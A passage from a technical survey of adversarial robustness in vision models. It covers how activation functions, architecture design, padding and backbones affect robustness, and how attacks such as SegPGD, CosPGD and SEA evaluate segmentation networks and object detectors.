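| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
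| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks are ordinary ReLU networks at inference, so the 3.9-point gain comes entirely from better training. The weight updates contributed more to this gain than the attack did.

Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised accuracy under PGD to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, reached 42.3%, with clean accuracy of 69.7%. Unlike ReLU, SiLU and softplus also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that outputs zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% under PGD.

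They also varied the smoothness of a single function, ELU, which has a kink at zero unless its parameter equals 1. As the parameter increased from 1 to 2, accuracy under PGD fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. A version of ELU that stays smooth for every parameter value lost at most 0.5 points over the same range.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the SiLU network's robustness, since a smoother gradient should make attacks stronger. The network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 PGD steps to 42.7% under 50, then barely changed between 50 and 200 steps. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack defeated the network completely.

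The benefit is less reliable on CIFAR-10. Softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU made the network clearly less robust. SiLU also raised the training error by 4.1 points, so the network had trouble fitting even the training data.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) later traced much of this inconsistency to the training recipe. With a standard recipe of 100 passes through the data, ReLU usually matched or beat smooth functions. With 400 passes, larger batches and averaged weights, SiLU did better. Smooth functions worked well only when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, did not apply to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation.

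The benefit also held on ImageNet, where Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, trained ResNet-50s with another fast method. Accuracy under 10-step PGD rose by 3.48 points with SiLU and 2.53 with GELU. Versions of SiLU with learned parameters did no better than plain SiLU. Reducing the number of activations in each ResNet-50 block from three to one, as in ConvNeXt, lowered average accuracy under attack from about 30% to 24.84%.

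### Width and depth

Adding layers or channels everywhere is an inefficient way to gain robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained 125 versions of a Wide ResNet, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of its three stages. Some versions with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and robustness varied by about 6 points among versions with about 20 million.

The best version had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It used half the parameters of the standard 5-5-5 network, which ranked 45th. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Reducing the number of channels in that stage worked slightly better still, but removing the stage lowered the result by two points.

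Their explanation involves the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. For a fully connected network with random weights, they prove that its expected value is at most

$$\prod_j\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. However, the usual initialisation sets $\sigma_j=\sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, so with equal widths each factor is $2\sqrt2$ however wide the layers are. The bound then depends only on depth, and it would favour shallow networks, which is the opposite of what later experiments found.

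Their measurements are more convincing. They divided the change in a trained network's output under PGD by the size of the perturbation. Shrinking the last stage lowered this ratio across the whole network, but shrinking the first stage lowered it only within that stage.

Huang, Lu and colleagues then compared networks that need similar amounts of computation. As they shifted computation from width to depth, robustness rose until the number of blocks and the widening factors, each summed over the stages, stood at about 7 to 3. Beyond that it fell quickly. They combined this rule with a new residual block in a family called RobustResNet. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with TRADES training, with computation in billions of operations per image:

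| Network | Parameters | Computation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 | 54.42% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 | 51.97% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 | 53.23% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 | 55.49% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 | 56.29% |

The 2021 team matched their improved network, WRN-34-R, to WRN-34-12 by parameter count, but it needs twice the computation because it has more channels in the early stages. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. RobustResNet-A2 is a better test of design because it beats WRN-34-12 by 3.5 points with 13% more computation and far fewer parameters. By comparison, making the standard network seven times larger, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, gained only 1.1 points.

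The new scaling rule alone added about two points, and the new block added about three. The largest gain within the block, two points under PGD, came from splitting each 3×3 convolution into groups of channels that feed into one another.

ImageNet networks usually have four stages instead of three. Peng and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that works for any number of stages $n$. They divided the width $W_i$ of each stage, in channels, by its depth $D_i$, in blocks, and averaged the result over all stages but the last:

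$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The most robust networks had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, where the ratio is the number of channels divided by the number of blocks, averaged over the first three stages. In a ResNet-50, these stages have 3, 4 and 6 blocks with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so the ratio is $(21.3+32+42.7)/3=32$. The modified network has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels, for a ratio of 9, and a single block in its last stage. With nearly the same number of parameters, accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 30.59% to 33.87%.

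The two teams disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, an add-on that averages each feature map to a single number, feeds these numbers through a small network and uses the output to scale each channel up or down. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it made networks less robust on CIFAR-10 unless they added a skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that it improved robustness by 2.05 points on ImageNet. They suggest that the small network was too narrow in the earlier tests, which reduced the number of channels by a factor of 16, while they used a factor of 4. Width can explain at most part of the disagreement, because in their own trials on a Wide ResNet the add-on reduced robustness only at factors above 32.

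### The first layers

Vision transformers cut an image into non-overlapping patches, usually 16×16 pixels, and turn each into a list of numbers. The convolutional network ConvNeXt does the same with 4×4 patches. A convolutional stem replaces this single large step with several overlapping 3×3 convolutions of stride 2.

Singh and colleagues tested both kinds of stem on three small networks. One of them, Isotropic ConvNeXt, cuts the image into 16×16 patches as a transformer does but processes them with convolutions. All the networks trained from random weights for 50 passes through ImageNet, on L∞ perturbations only. The attacks had budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1, which limits the sum of all the changes:

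| Network | Stem | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patches | 31.7% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 33.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-S | Patches | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |

The convolutional stem helped a little against the kind of attack used in training and much more against the other two, although it adds almost no parameters. The benefit was smaller in larger networks. For ConvNeXt-B, it was 0.04 points against L∞ attacks and 1.5 against L2 attacks.

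Singh and colleagues leave the cause open, but overlapping convolutions may spread the gradient more evenly over pixels than patches do. Spreading the same total gradient over more pixels weakens L2 attacks but not L∞ ones, as in the comparison of averaging and skipping. It also weakens L1 attacks, which to first order raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the largest single entry of the gradient. The gains should then appear mainly for L2 and L1, as they did for ConvNeXt-T. Measuring the gradient's L1 norm, L2 norm and largest entry on pairs of these networks would test this explanation.

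Peng and colleagues varied the overlap in a ResNet-50 by giving it a stem with a 4×4 kernel and reducing the stride from 4, which gives no overlap, to 1. Accuracy under PGD rose steadily from 31.68% to 33.20%. A smaller stride also gives the next layer a larger feature map, so overlap may not be the only reason for the gain.

Even the version without overlap beat the original ResNet-50 stem, at 30.59%. Replacing the original stem's max pooling with a stride in the first residual block gave 33.08%. But the gains from different choices are not additive. Improving the stem added only one point after Peng and colleagues had corrected the width and depth.

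### Kernel size, padding and normalisation

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained small ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3×3 to 9×9. They attacked the ordinarily trained networks at a low budget, 1/255 for L∞, because almost all of them dropped to near zero at 8/255. The adversarially trained ones faced the full 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over ten training runs, was:

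| Kernel | Ordinary training, low budget | Adversarial training, high budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 8.52% | 36.88% |
| 5×5 | 17.69% | 37.48% |
| 7×7 | 29.06% | 37.42% |
| 9×9 | 39.18% | 37.49% |

In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, large kernels more than quadrupled robust accuracy under ordinary training but added only about half a point under adversarial training. A 9×9 kernel has nine times as many weights as a 3×3 one, so the comparison doesn't isolate kernel size. The small gain under adversarial training nearly agrees with the 2022 study by Huang, Lu and colleagues, who trained all their networks adversarially and found no benefit from larger kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper describe their result for ordinary training as contradicting that study, but it didn't test ordinary training.

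Padding adds a border around a feature map so that a convolution doesn't shrink it. The border usually consists of zeros, but it can also mirror the image (reflect), repeat the edge pixels (replicate) or continue from the opposite side (circular). For adversarially trained networks with 3×3 kernels, the results were:

| Padding | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 71.84% | 36.88% |
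| Reflect | 73.11% | 36.82% |
| Replicate | 70.79% | 35.91% |
| Circular | 69.17% | 32.09% |

Reflect padding raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points with no real loss of robustness, but it made each convolution over a third slower. Circular padding was the worst choice at every kernel size.

When Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy over several separate attacks, zero padding was never the best mode. They worry that AutoAttack scores obscure this, because AutoAttack starts with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and zero padding did better than the other modes against the L∞ version of that attack. Robustness at a given L∞ budget depends on the worst result on each image rather than the average, so this is not a fault in AutoAttack. But their average also includes L2 attacks, and an L∞ score doesn't measure robustness to those.

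Padding also changes where attacks concentrate. On ordinarily trained networks, L∞ perturbations were unusually strong or weak in the outermost pixels, depending on the attack. The transpose rule predicts some unevenness there. With a 3-wide kernel of equal weights and zero padding, an edge pixel contributes to two outputs and each interior pixel to three. With reflect padding, the edge pixel still counts twice, but its neighbour counts four times. Adversarial training removed most of these anomalies under L∞ attacks.

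There is less evidence on normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using averages over a batch of training images, then uses fixed averages once training ends. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets were more robust with batch normalisation than with three alternatives, including layer normalisation, which computes its averages from each image separately. Yet the robust ConvNeXts that Singh and colleagues trained use layer normalisation in their stems, so robustness evidently doesn't require batch normalisation throughout the network.

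### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Around 2021, several comparisons suggested that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Gavrikov and Keuper report, for example, that Tang and colleagues tested many networks and concluded that transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to natural noise. Other researchers compared ordinarily trained networks of both kinds and found that the ranking depended on the attack.

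Bai and colleagues replied in the same year that convolutional networks and transformers are about equally robust if they have similar size and training. Singh and colleagues report that the team's ResNet-50 kept 35.54% accuracy under L∞ attacks and its ViT-S 36.56%. Under L2 attacks, which neither had trained on, the ResNet-50 kept only 18.16% and the ViT-S 41.40%. A ConvNeXt-T from another group, which is also convolutional, reached 45.32%, so convolution itself does not explain the gap.

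Singh and colleagues made the comparison again with ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, which need almost the same computation. They improved the training step by step, and each row adds one change to the row above:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 passes | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 |
| Starting weights from ordinary training | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 |
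| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| 300 passes | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 |
| Convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.1% | 1.4 |

Both networks were trained with the same recipe in each row, but the lead varied from 1.4 to 7.3 points. Heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, helped ConvNeXt at once but helped the transformer only with longer training. An identical recipe can therefore favour one architecture, and a fairer test would train each with the recipe that suits it best.

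Among the large versions with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B under L∞ attacks by 56.14% to 54.66%. ViT-B led under L2 attacks by 56.30% to 49.12% and under L1 attacks by 32.06% to 23.34%. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither is the clear winner.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) object in *NERO-Net* that most of these studies cover only adversarially trained networks, which makes it hard to see how robust an architecture is in itself. The objection is fair, because even when two networks differ only in architecture, the architecture may cause a difference in robustness either by making the network harder to fool or by making adversarial training work better. The experiment with ReLU's derivative is a clear case of better training.

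They therefore used an evolutionary search that gives every candidate ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The search scored candidates by clean accuracy $C$ and by $A$, the share of correctly classified images that survive FGSM at 8/255:

$$F=\frac{17\,C A}{C+16A}.$$

This formula gives clean accuracy much more weight. The search started from NSGA-Net, a network that an earlier evolutionary method had produced. Valentim and colleagues then retrained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that survived:

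| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary, 20-step PGD | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack (L∞) | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial, APGD (L2) | 60.79% | 70.98% |

With ordinary training, NERO-Net resisted the single-step attack FGSM but had almost no robustness to PGD. The search had mostly found a network on which FGSM works badly. Valentim and colleagues knew that FGSM overestimates robustness, but chose it because every candidate would have scored near zero under a stronger attack. A smaller perturbation budget would also have avoided those near-zero scores. At the low budget that Gavrikov and Keuper used, ordinarily trained networks had accuracies from about 5% to 39% under the full AutoAttack.

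After adversarial training, NSGA-Net overtook NERO-Net under L∞ attacks, although NERO-Net has eight times as many parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed a different training recipe. Under L2 attacks, however, NERO-Net classified about 60% of all images correctly, against 52% for NSGA-Net. As with convolutional stems, the architecture affected how well L∞ training carried over to another kind of attack.

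So far, robustness under ordinary training has been a poor predictor of robustness under adversarial training. Larger kernels greatly changed robustness under ordinary training but had hardly any effect under adversarial training. NERO-Net did better on FGSM before adversarial training but worse on AutoAttack after it.

A theorem from the same year supports the view that architecture alone offers little protection. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) consider convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step changes the answer. For most inputs $x$ with $d$ values, the length of this step is at most a constant times $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$. For a 224×224 colour image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.26%. The proof has three parts:

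1. The output is probably small, at most some constant $a$ in size.
2. The gradient at $x$ probably has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$.

Following the gradient downhill (or uphill, if the output is negative) for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3}=\tfrac43a$, which is enough to reverse its sign. A single straight step also reverses the sign, though the proof is slightly longer.

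The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough image and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The theorem also requires a minimum number of input channels, and the number of channels can't grow much from layer to layer. The convolutions wrap around at the image edges and keep the resolution fixed, so the proof doesn't cover strides or pooling. The constant depends on the depth and the activation function, so architecture still has some influence on how large the step must be.

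Most importantly, the theorem assumes random weights and therefore describes networks before training. Adversarial training can find weights that are far from typical, so the theorem does not contradict any of the gains in this section.

### How much of the progress is due to architecture?

Peng and colleagues trained WRN-70-16, the large network behind many record results, with and without their design rules. They did this with CIFAR-10 alone and with extra images from a diffusion model that had learned from the same dataset. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

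| Training images | Standard design | Improved design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Synthetic images and the accompanying changes to the training recipe raised the standard network's robust accuracy by 20.5 points. The improved design added between 0.4 and 1.9 points, and its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. The design was more useful for reducing the size of the network. With a million synthetic images, an improved WRN-28-10 with 37 million parameters reached 65.11% robust accuracy, matching the standard WRN-70-16, which has 267 million.

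Architecture has made a larger difference on ImageNet. With the same training, the combined design rules raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14% without adding parameters. Better training produced a similar gain in an unchanged ConvNeXt-T, from 37.1% to 48.6%.

The network that scored 71.07% led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in 2023. By 2026, according to Bunzel's survey, the leader had reached 75.28%. On ImageNet, the best result Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 was 57.3%, and the 2026 leader scores 62.12%. Leaderboard entries can differ in data, size, training and architecture at once, so we would need controlled comparisons like the one on WRN-70-16 to tell how much each contributed to these later gains.

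## Do the findings for classifiers hold for segmentation and object detection?

Backbone choice and adversarial pre-training affect the robustness of segmentation networks and object detectors, as they do for classifiers. Attacks and training recipes designed for classifiers work less well on these tasks. Unmodified classifier attacks miss many successful perturbations, so several published robustness figures for segmentation and detection were far too high.

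### Why plain PGD is weak against segmentation

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, whereas a single perturbation has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more to fool a segmentation network completely. PGD usually maximises the sum of the cross-entropy losses over all pixels, which can keep rising without any more pixels changing label.

The reason is that the derivative of a pixel's cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of its correct class is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. A correctly labelled pixel with $p_y=0.9$ contributes a derivative of size 0.1, while one that the attack has already pushed into a wrong class, with $p_y=0.001$, contributes 0.999. The misclassified pixels therefore have the most influence on the attack's next step, even though changing them further does not help the attack.

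Running PGD for longer partly makes up for this. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, attacked several adversarially trained versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255. One of them used DDC-AT, an earlier defence that adds extra branches to the network during training. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

| Training | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 3-step PGD examples | 28.79 | 17.3 | 3.95 |
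| DDC-AT | 24.40 | 20.90 | 12.97 |
| On 7-step PGD examples | 26.00 | 24.75 | 22.8 |

The network trained on 3-step examples looks the most robust after 10 attack steps but is the least robust after 100. So a short attack can lead to the wrong ranking of the models as well as inaccurate scores.

### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into a part for correctly labelled pixels, $P^T$, and a part for wrongly labelled ones, $P^F$:

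$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{i\in P^T}L_i+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{i\in P^F}L_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. The first step ignores the wrong pixels, and by the last step both groups count almost equally. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout worked less well, because some of them became correct again once the attack stopped pushing on them.

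*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the split with a gradual weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct label, which equals $p_y/\lVert p\rVert_2$. This is near 1 for a confident correct prediction and near 0 for a confident wrong one. A gradual weight also suits tasks like optical flow, where a prediction isn't simply right or wrong.

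*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) added three more losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is already misclassified. A balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero.

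The table below shows how each of the two example pixels influences the attack on a network with two classes. The CosPGD row is computed by holding the weight constant during differentiation.

| Loss | Correct pixel ($p_y=0.9$) | Wrong pixel ($p_y=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.001 |
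| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.003 |

Halfway through a SegPGD attack, the wrong pixel again pulls more than three times as hard as the correct one.

The balanced loss is there because of the way mIoU works. Evaluators compute mIoU over the whole test set at once, so an attack can't minimise it one image at a time. But if $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives for a class, then

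$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\le\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

and the right-hand side is simply the share of that class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Averaged over classes, it gives an upper bound on mIoU, which an attack can push down image by image if it gives pixels of rare classes more weight.

### How far the figures fell

Croce and colleagues combined the three losses in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA runs APGD for 300 steps on each loss. The first 30% of the steps use twice the permitted budget, and the next 30% use one and a half times the budget. The last 40% use the permitted budget, starting from the earlier result projected back into the allowed region. Starting with a larger budget helped because attacks that stayed within the permitted budget from the start sometimes got stuck. SEA then keeps the most damaging result for each image. For mIoU, this takes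 a greedy search because the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others.

The networks below were a PSPNet with DDC-AT and several UPerNets, a newer segmentation design, with ConvNeXt-T backbones. ADE20K is a dataset with 150 classes. The scores are again mIoU in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Clean | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary training, VOC | 77.2 | 0.5/255 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
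| PSPNet, DDC-AT, VOC | 76.0 | 2/255 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| UPerNet, adversarial training, VOC | 75.9 | 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| The same network | 75.9 | 8/255 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| The same network | 75.9 | 12/255 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| UPerNet, 2-step adversarial training, ADE20K | 36.4 | 0.5/255 | 14.6 | 12.2 | 5.1 |

SegPGD, one of the older attacks, did as well as the whole ensemble against the adversarially trained UPerNet at 4/255, the budget used to train that network. The older attacks overestimate robustness at larger budgets and on weaker networks, where an attack can fool many pixels but not all of them.

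DDC-AT's measured robustness fell the most under stronger attacks. On VOC at 8/255, Gu and colleagues measured its mIoU at 28.46% under 10 steps of PGD and 10.51% under 100. In the later tests, 300 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 1.3% and SEA reduced it to 0%.

SEA's advantage comes partly from running three attacks, which take 900 steps in total, while each other attack takes 300. But the best single loss, also with 300 steps, lowered the UPerNet's mIoU at 12/255 to 6.7%, less than half the mIoU under SegPGD.

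Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD clearly outperforms SegPGD, but SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more in all 18 comparisons by Croce and colleagues. Croce's team had to write its own versions of both attacks, and running them for 300 steps may not suit CosPGD, which is meant to work in few steps.

Unlike AutoAttack, SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradient. Croce and colleagues consider this unlikely for adversarially trained networks. They are more sceptical about defences that filter the image, including the Wiener filter that exploits ICNet's grid patterns, because these have only been tested against attacks with limited budgets.

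### Networks that read several scales

An early study appeared to find an architectural defence. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared eight segmentation architectures, and the most robust was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. This version enlarges the three sets of predictions to a common resolution and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel.

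Attacks made at one scale transferred poorly to another. The table shows the share of its clean score that each network kept on VOC when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The iterative attack took 10 steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack built on | Full size, one step | Three scales, one step | Full size, iterative | Three scales, iterative |
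|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size branch | 93.6% | 83.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Full-size branch | 37.7% | 62.3% | 15.5% | 91.9% |
| All three branches | 37.2% | 53.1% | 16.8% | 21.5% |

The three-scale network keeps 91.9% of its score when the attack uses the gradient through the full-size branch alone, but only 21.5% when it uses the gradient through all three branches. Most of the apparent robustness to the first attack is therefore due to the attack ignoring the other two branches.

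Arnab and colleagues avoided this mistake in their main comparison, where the attack on the three-scale network used all its branches. That network still led the full-size network by 6 points under the iterative attack (21.5% against 15.5%), down from 15 points under the single-step attack. The lead may be real, since a perturbation that has to work at three sizes is more constrained, but it may also shrink further with more steps, because 10 is few for segmentation. Switching between branches probably doesn't explain the lead, as averaging the three predictions gave similar results to keeping the most confident one.

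The Cityscapes results also suggest that these attacks were weak. At large perturbation budgets, a single FGSM step did more damage than the iterative attack. The iterative attack could have reached the same perturbation in small steps, so it was evidently optimizing a poor objective.

Later work supports the sceptical reading but doesn't settle it. Gu and colleagues attacked ordinary networks on VOC with 100 steps of PGD, which reduced mIoU to 3.37% for PSPNet and 2.85% for DeepLabv3, a successor to the network that had led in 2017. DeepLab no longer had an advantage over PSPNet, but because this was a different version, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the three scales. They also cite a later attack that transfers well between segmentation networks, which had been thought to inherently resist transfer.

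Arnab and colleagues showed that this kind of protection can disappear when the attack accounts for it. Random JPEG compression, blurring and colour changes all made DeepLab v2 look much more robust at first. But when the researchers attacked it using EOT with 10 random draws and skipped the JPEG step on the backward pass, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and the colour changes didn't help at all.

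### Backbone or detection head?

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The usual score is average precision (AP), which combines how many of the objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. AP50 counts a box as correct if it has the right label and an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box.

A detector's loss sums classification and position errors over all boxes, so an attacker has to decide which to maximise. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran three versions of 20-step PGD: one on the classification loss, one on the position loss, and one on both with weights for rare classes.

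Li and colleagues began by retesting published defences. One of these, AARD, trains an extra network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Its developers had reported 41.5% AP50 under attack. Li and colleagues used the released model and the same budget of 8/255, and changed only the PGD step size, from the full budget to a quarter of it. AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended detector.

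The main experiment separated the two parts of a detector. The backbone, usually a classifier trained on ImageNet, extracts features, and the head turns them into boxes. Earlier defences had started from an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Li and colleagues started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained the whole detector on COCO, a dataset with 80 types of object, at a budget of 4/255.

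They did this with three very different heads. Faster R-CNN proposes candidate boxes and then refines them, FCOS predicts a box directly at each position, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict all the boxes as a set. The table gives AP50 under whichever of the three attacks was worst for that detector:

| Head | ResNet-50, ordinary pre-training | ResNet-50, adversarial pre-training | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial pre-training |
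|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.6% | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| FCOS | 16.6% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| DN-DETR | 17.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% |

Adversarial pre-training added 7 to 10 points, and switching to ConvNeXt-T added another 3.5 to 7. With the backbone fixed, the best and worst heads differed by at most 3.4 points.

The second gain comes partly from training, since the two backbones came from different research groups that used different recipes. Li and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-T that a third group had trained with a weaker recipe. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN scored 29.8% with this backbone, 32.4% with the better-trained ConvNeXt-T and 25.5% with the ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T therefore beat ResNet-50 with either recipe, though the stronger recipe widened the gap.

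The new method also changed the optimiser and lowered the backbone's learning rate, so Li and colleagues tested these changes separately with Faster R-CNN on VOC, at 8/255. With the older optimiser and the normal learning rate, replacing the ordinary backbone with the robust one raised AP50 under the classification attack from 19.0% to 29.0%. Freezing the robust backbone and training only the head gave 28.8%. The new optimiser at the normal learning rate gave only 21.2%, evidently because it overwrote what the backbone had learned. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of that raised AP50 to 32.2%.

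Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. To test this, they adversarially trained only half of the weights in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Training the half nearer the image gave 38.56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 9.88% for the other half.

However, the backbones in the detector comparison were adversarially pre-trained on all of ImageNet, whereas none of the heads had any adversarial pre-training. The comparison shows that the choice among these heads matters little, but not what a head with comparable pre-training would add.

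Li and colleagues used the result to redesign the detectors. They added three blocks to the ConvNeXt-T backbone and made the heads smaller. AP50 under the classification attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and the detectors ran no slower.

### Can the large benchmarks rank architectures?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers many more designs: 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, most of them with standard training. For segmentation, it uses PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 steps and records the worst score. For detection, it uses PGD and BIM, which is repeated FGSM without a random start.

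The L∞ budget for segmentation was 8/255, which reduced almost every model's score to near zero. According to the benchmark's own analysis, this is too strong to reveal any correlation. Under SEA, Croce and colleagues' ordinary UPerNet kept 36.9% mIoU on VOC at 0.25/255, 8.6% at 0.5/255 and 0.6% at 1/255, so ordinarily trained networks probably differ measurably only below 1/255.

Models did better under the L2 attacks than under the L∞ attacks, and those with higher clean scores also scored higher under attack. The L2 budget, which the benchmark lists as 64, may explain both findings. If this means brightness levels out of 255, it is enough to change each value of a 512×512 colour image by only 0.07 levels, compared with 8 levels under the L∞ budget, and an attack that small leaves much of the clean ranking in place. If the scale were instead 0 to 1, the budget would allow 18 levels per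 value, and the models would hardly have done better than under L∞.

The number of attack steps is also a problem, because it can change which model looks more robust. The benchmark uses 20 steps on the grounds that only the models' relative order matters. On VOC, however, Gu and colleagues found that a PSPNet trained on 3-step SegPGD examples scored higher than one trained on 7-step PGD examples after 20 attack steps (20.69% to 19.39%) but lower after 100 (14.49% to 16.97%). The large upsampling kernels also lost most of their lead between 3 and 100 steps.

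With these limits in mind, the benchmark's comparisons of architecture families are modest:

- For detectors, transformer backbones were only marginally more robust to attack than convolutional ones. They were clearly better on images with ordinary damage, though ConvNeXt-B came close.
- The number of parameters predicted robustness poorly in segmentation. Mask2Former resisted both kinds of attack better than InternImage, which is much larger.
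- The backbone could outweigh the rest of the detector. TOOD was relatively robust with the transformer backbone Swin-B and among the least robust with ConvNeXt-B.

The last result reverses the usual ranking of ConvNeXt, which did well in Li and colleagues' detectors. Unlike the ConvNeXt here, theirs was adversarially trained, which can change such rankings for classifiers too.

### What carries over from classifiers

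Adversarial pre-training helps segmentation as well. Croce and colleagues trained UPerNets on VOC from ordinary and from robust ConvNeXt-T backbones, and attacked them with SEA:

| Backbone at the start | PGD steps in training | Passes through the data | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
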